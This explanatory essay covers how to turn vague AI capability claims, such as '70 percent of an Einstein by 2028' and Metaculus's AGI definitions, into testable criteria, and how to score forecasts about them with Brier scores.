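A human baseline can be harder to beat than it seems if it excludes people who failed the task. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that players have to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the foundation tested roughly 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. In one test setup, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 percent of levels. If only 40 percent of players complete a level, the median finisher has done better than 80 percent of all players, whereas most readers would assume that "the median" means better than half.

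Without a threshold, supporters and critics can disagree about whether a score of 60 percent is a pass. A threshold such as "better than everyone tested" is hard to use because it depends on how good the best person in the sample happened to be. Burnell and colleagues also note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to estimate, and they use the 99th percentile instead in their example of a very strong system.

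The help a model is allowed to use can be enough to decide whether a forecast about it comes true. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9 percent with an OpenAI adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. A forecast that Astra would score at least 90 percent would therefore be true only with the adapter.

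Prediction markets, where people bet on events, have produced some careful rules about what help an AI system may have. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved* concerns RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. A system's computing may cost no more than a person would be paid for equally good work, so if an engineer would earn $800 for the task, the limit is $800. The system may also make many attempts and keep the best, because the people who did the tasks could see their scores as they worked. Manifold adjusts or disqualifies a score if leaked training data has raised it substantially.

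A claim without a date can't turn out false, because its supporters can always wait longer. Even "by 2028" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. The criteria also have to specify whether the system must be built, tested or announced by that date, since a company may build it months before anyone tests or announces it.

If nobody names a judge, the person who made the claim often ends up judging it. A good judge has enough expertise to understand the results and no stake in them. Such people are hard to find because many experts in the field work for AI companies or have publicly criticized them.

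Publishing the criteria early prevents people from adjusting the threshold to fit the result. The criteria should also specify how to score the claim if nobody runs the test. Counting it as false lets critics win by refusing to pay for the test, while counting it as cancelled lets a company avoid losing by refusing to take part. Both rules are flawed, but it is better to choose one in advance than after the deadline.

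### "70 percent of an Einstein by 2028"

Suppose somebody claims that AI will be 70 percent of an Einstein by 2028. "Einstein" here most plausibly refers to the ability to do original theoretical physics. No single test measures that ability well, so it is better to replace the claim with four questions about different parts of the ability.

The four questions share some conditions. Developers must hand over a finished system by December 31, 2028, and nobody may help it once a test begins. The system can spend $60,000 on computing for each task, which is six months' pay for a physicist earning $120,000 a year. Five physicists without financial ties to AI companies judge the results by the end of 2030. A question that nobody tests is void, but a developer that withdraws after a test has started gets a "no".

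1. **Blinded comparison.** Forty experienced theoretical physicists each write a research paper on a broad topic, and the system writes one on each of the same topics. Editors put the papers in a common format. Three specialists then pick the better paper in each pair without knowing who wrote it. The answer is yes if the system wins at least 20 of the 40 pairs.
2. **Withheld discoveries.** The system tries to match ten measurable improvements that researchers published after its training data ended. It has no access to the papers, and its score on each is its gain as a share of theirs, up to 100 percent. The answer is yes if it averages at least 70 percent.
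3. **Open problems.** The system tries 30 unsolved problems in theoretical physics that specialists have rated as important in advance. The answer is yes if it solves at least three.
4. **General relativity.** Developers train a system only on text from before 1907. The answer is yes if, in at least 2 of 20 runs, it arrives at equations equivalent to the ones Einstein published in November 1915.

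These criteria can still give the wrong result. In the blinded comparison, a system exactly as good as the physicists would win the 20 or more pairs needed to pass only 56 percent of the time. A weaker system, with a 40 percent chance of winning each pair, would pass 13 percent of the time. More pairs would reduce both errors but require more physicists. The specialists should also guess which paper came from the system, because the comparison isn't really blind if they are nearly always right.

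The limit of 100 percent on each withheld discovery also prevents an unusually large gain on one from offsetting failures on the others. Without the limit, a system that made seven times the human gain on one improvement and none on the other nine would average 70 percent instead of 10 percent.

### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters can now give each question a probability, and a Brier score measures how far that probability was from the outcome:

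Brier score = (p − o)².

Here p is the probability of a yes, and o is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. The table gives the scores of an imaginary cautious forecaster:

| Question | Probability of yes | Score if yes | Score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded comparison | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
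| Withheld discoveries | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Open problems | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| General relativity | 5% | 0.9025 | 0.0025 |

An enthusiast might give the same four questions probabilities of 80, 90, 70 and 50 percent. Their average scores would depend on what happened:

| Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to all four | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Yes to the first two only | 0.18 | 0.20 |
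| No to all four | 0.13 | 0.55 |

In the middle case, the enthusiast is right about two questions but loses narrowly because their 70 percent forecast on the open problems was far off.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30 percent chance expects a score of 0.21 from saying 30 percent, 0.30 from saying 0 percent, and 0.25 from saying 50 percent.

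A real example is the question of whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that Eliezer Yudkowsky put the chance above 16 percent and the AI researcher Paul Christiano put it below 8 percent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the forecast of a gold medal as correct because Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 contest.

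If Yudkowsky had forecast exactly 16 percent and Christiano exactly 8 percent, they would have scored 0.71 and 0.85. Without a gold medal, the scores would have been 0.03 and 0.01. Lower scores are better, so Yudkowsky did better, although both would have improved their scores by forecasting 50 percent. This one result is weak evidence about who is the better forecaster, because Yudkowsky gave it only twice the probability that Christiano did.

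The olympiad forecast was easy to grade because the contest has an official standard for gold. No such standard exists for Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, but the same site had to grade it too, and marked it as missed. One of the five forecasts the site had settled by September 2026 came true. That 20 percent doesn't measure how well people forecast AI in general, because the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions.

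Brier scores are comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions, since easy questions produce low scores for everyone. Their forecasts must also be processed the same way. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a language model that scored 0.0934 on 177 questions, slightly better than a human crowd's 0.0952. But the researchers had statistically adjusted the model's probabilities and not the crowd's. Without the adjustment, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

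### What the rewritten claim leaves out

The 70 percent figure still appears only in the question about withheld discoveries, where it is a share of the improvements that some researchers made, and Einstein still appears only in the question about general relativity. The system might get a yes on the first three questions and a no on the fourth, and those results could not be converted into a percentage of a person's ability.

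Someone who needs a single answer could decide in advance that three yeses out of four make the claim true. That rule would be reasonable, but it would be their own definition of "70 percent of an Einstein", and the speaker may have had a different definition or none at all.

The questions also barely test the ability to find a problem, because the testers choose the topics, the improvements and the open problems. The first question leaves some room for choice because its topics are broad. If the testers set no topic, the judges would have to compare papers about unrelated subjects.

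### Metaculus's questions about general AI

The forecasting website Metaculus has tried to make "artificial general intelligence" precise since January 2020. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested* requires one unified system to meet four conditions, which it describes as easy for a typical college-educated person:

- passing a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell them apart
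- scoring at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas
- reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

These conditions are far more precise than "Einstein-level", but people still disputed parts of them. Metaculus's staff had to clarify that the Turing test needs reasonably well-informed judges who try to expose the machine. "Unified" is also ambiguous, because developers could train one network on exactly these four tasks. The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data is hard to check unless a company reveals that data.

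Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) reported a claim by Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, that AI had met every condition except the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4. But these are three models, and Metaculus requires a single system to meet all the conditions. His claim shows how close AI had come on separate tasks, and how easily even a careful reader can overlook a condition.

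The wording also allows developers to settle the question without a public test. The copy of the criteria on Manifold lists three ways for the question to resolve, whichever comes first: a demonstration, a "confident credible statement" by the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses. A statement is easier to make than a demonstration, but the developers making it have the most to gain from a positive result.

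The page's current title, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Anthony, 2020), is more modest than the original. In October 2025, its forecasters expected such a system in October 2027. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave August 2028. The estimate became ten months later while AI was improving quickly at mathematics and programming. That would be odd for a forecast of general ability, but it makes sense if forecasters were mainly estimating when someone would choose to test a leading model on *Montezuma's Revenge* under the right conditions.

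Metaculus has a harder question about the "first general AI system". To qualify, a system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, show expert knowledge across many fields, do well on programming problems and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. The robot condition makes the question broader, but a system could revolutionize physics and still fail because it couldn't assemble the car.

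### Definitions that depend on a panel, a company or a profit

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gave its expert panel a stricter definition, under which AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The word "every" makes this standard extremely demanding. If there were 500 such occupations and a system had an independent 99 percent chance of meeting the standard in each, it would have less than a 1 percent chance of meeting it in all 500.

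The institute asked when most members of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which replaces hundreds of separate tests with one vote. A vote will always produce an answer, although the members may interpret the definition differently by then. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel would agree before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Together, these figures imply roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, so quoting that date without the condition overstates the experts' confidence.

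OpenAI set a clear deadline for building an "automated research intern" but had a weak test for whether it had succeeded. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that the company would have one by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported its progress on September 6. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company defines the intern as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

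The definition includes no success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 35 percent of internal tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and readers can't tell whether 35 percent is enough to say the agents "can carry out" such tasks. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) also notes that the company set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded itself. OpenAI may well have been honest, but outsiders can't find out whether another judge would have agreed.

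According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the published figure of 3.1 workdays of work by agents measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The company's next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. An outside group could still write criteria for testing that claim, including a success rate, before the result is known.

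*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, made predictions that its writers later graded as a percentage of the forecast pace. If it had predicted that a score would rise from 40 to 80 in a year and the score rose to 64, progress would have been at 60 percent of that pace. This grade is more informative than marking the prediction wrong, and it is meaningful because the prediction gave start and end points.

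The percentage still depends on the scale. Suppose someone predicts that an AI's time horizon will rise from 1 hour to 16 hours, and it reaches 4. That is 20 percent of the predicted progress in hours (3 of 15), but 50 percent in doublings (2 of 4). Graders should therefore choose the scale when the forecast is made. Averaging these percentages over many predictions also requires weights, as any combined score does.

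The reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft seems much easier to test because it refers to money, though it still leaves room for argument. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that AGI would exist only once OpenAI's systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform people at most commercially valuable work. An ability to generate $100 billion in profit is much harder to verify than the profit itself.

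Profit also depends on demand and competition, which can change while ability stays the same. Notes from the Circus gives the example of a translator whose rates fall because of machine translation, though she is no less intelligent. An AI system could miss the $100 billion threshold because a competitor offered an equally good system for free.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). This was an improvement, since a declaration affected OpenAI's and Microsoft's rights and payments. But six months later the payments no longer depended on the panel. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments to it continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Tech Trenches reports that in September Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", which nobody can check, and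 added that he personally thought "we're there".

### Do precise criteria miss the point?

Someone who compares AI with Einstein may care about originality, depth or the feeling of reading a great idea, and no list of tests captures all of that. For example, a system could meet all four Metaculus conditions without seeming generally intelligent. Another could help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but fail the conditions because it hadn't explored all 24 rooms of an Atari game.

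This is a good reason not to treat one test as the whole claim, but it doesn't justify having no test. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, observes that companies promising AGI within a few quarters usually use a much lower standard than the public has in mind. Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that this misleads students choosing what to study and executives choosing what to fund. If companies had to publish their criteria, people could see the lower standard.

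Forecasters can also ask separately whether a system could meet the criteria without being what the question is meant to identify. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve according to whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system that meets Metaculus's criteria AGI. Traders put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76 percent, but this is weak evidence because the market is tiny and depends on one person's opinion. The same approach can be used with a panel, whose overall judgment is compared with the answer to the precise question. A disagreement between them would show that the criteria need work.

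Someone who says before the test that it misses the point may have found a real flaw, but anyone who raises this objection only after losing should have to explain why they accepted the criteria.

### Training to the target

One drawback of publishing criteria early is that developers can train their systems to meet them. Suppose a test has 100 public questions and a system has memorized the answers to 60. If it can work out half of the other 40, it scores 80 percent. On new questions it would score 50 percent, so memorization added 30 points.

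Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without cheating. Ng points out that when a test set is public, teams end up doing this at least indirectly, for example by keeping the changes that raise the score. He instead proposes the Turing-AGI Test, in which a judge designs several days of work without telling the system or the human competitor in advance what it will involve. The judge might train both as call center operators, have them take calls and give them feedback. The system passes if it does the job as well as a skilled person.

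Hidden tasks make memorization much harder, but two judges might design tasks of very different difficulty, so passing would not mean the same thing with each. Using several judges and assigning their tasks at random would make the result fairer. A developer that runs its own model can also see the tasks as they come in, so testers need to replace them regularly or run the model on computers that the developer can't monitor.

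Using several different measures also helps guard against training to the target. A company can tune its system to one set of open problems, but this will not help much in a blinded comparison or a test of a model trained only on old books. If the score on a public test rises sharply while the other scores stay flat, training to the target is a likely explanation. The measures must differ in substance, since scores on three sets of similar mathematics questions would all rise together.

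Outside judges help with cases the criteria don't anticipate, but they need rules too. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* criticizes prediction markets for repeatedly "gaming resolution criteria", so following the exact wording can produce a result nobody intended. A useful compromise is to publish each condition's purpose along with its wording and let the judges depart from the wording only by a large majority. They would have to explain any departure so that others could check whether they had moved the threshold.

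The same article reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. They could soon make it easy to get a probability for almost any well-written claim about AI, including claims by AI companies, and writing the question would then take more effort than getting the forecast.

### A checklist for someone else's claim

- What result would show that the claim is false?
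- Does it concern a test score, a rank, a kind of discovery or an amount of work?
- If it includes a percentage, what do 0 and 100 percent stand for?
- Which people is the system supposed to match, and did anyone test them on the same tasks?
- How many tasks did the system fail, and how many attempts did it get?
- What did it cost, and what help did people or special software provide?
- Could the system have seen the answers, or could its developer have trained it for this test?
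- Who judged the result, and what did they stand to gain?
- Which of these details did the claimant publish before the result came in?
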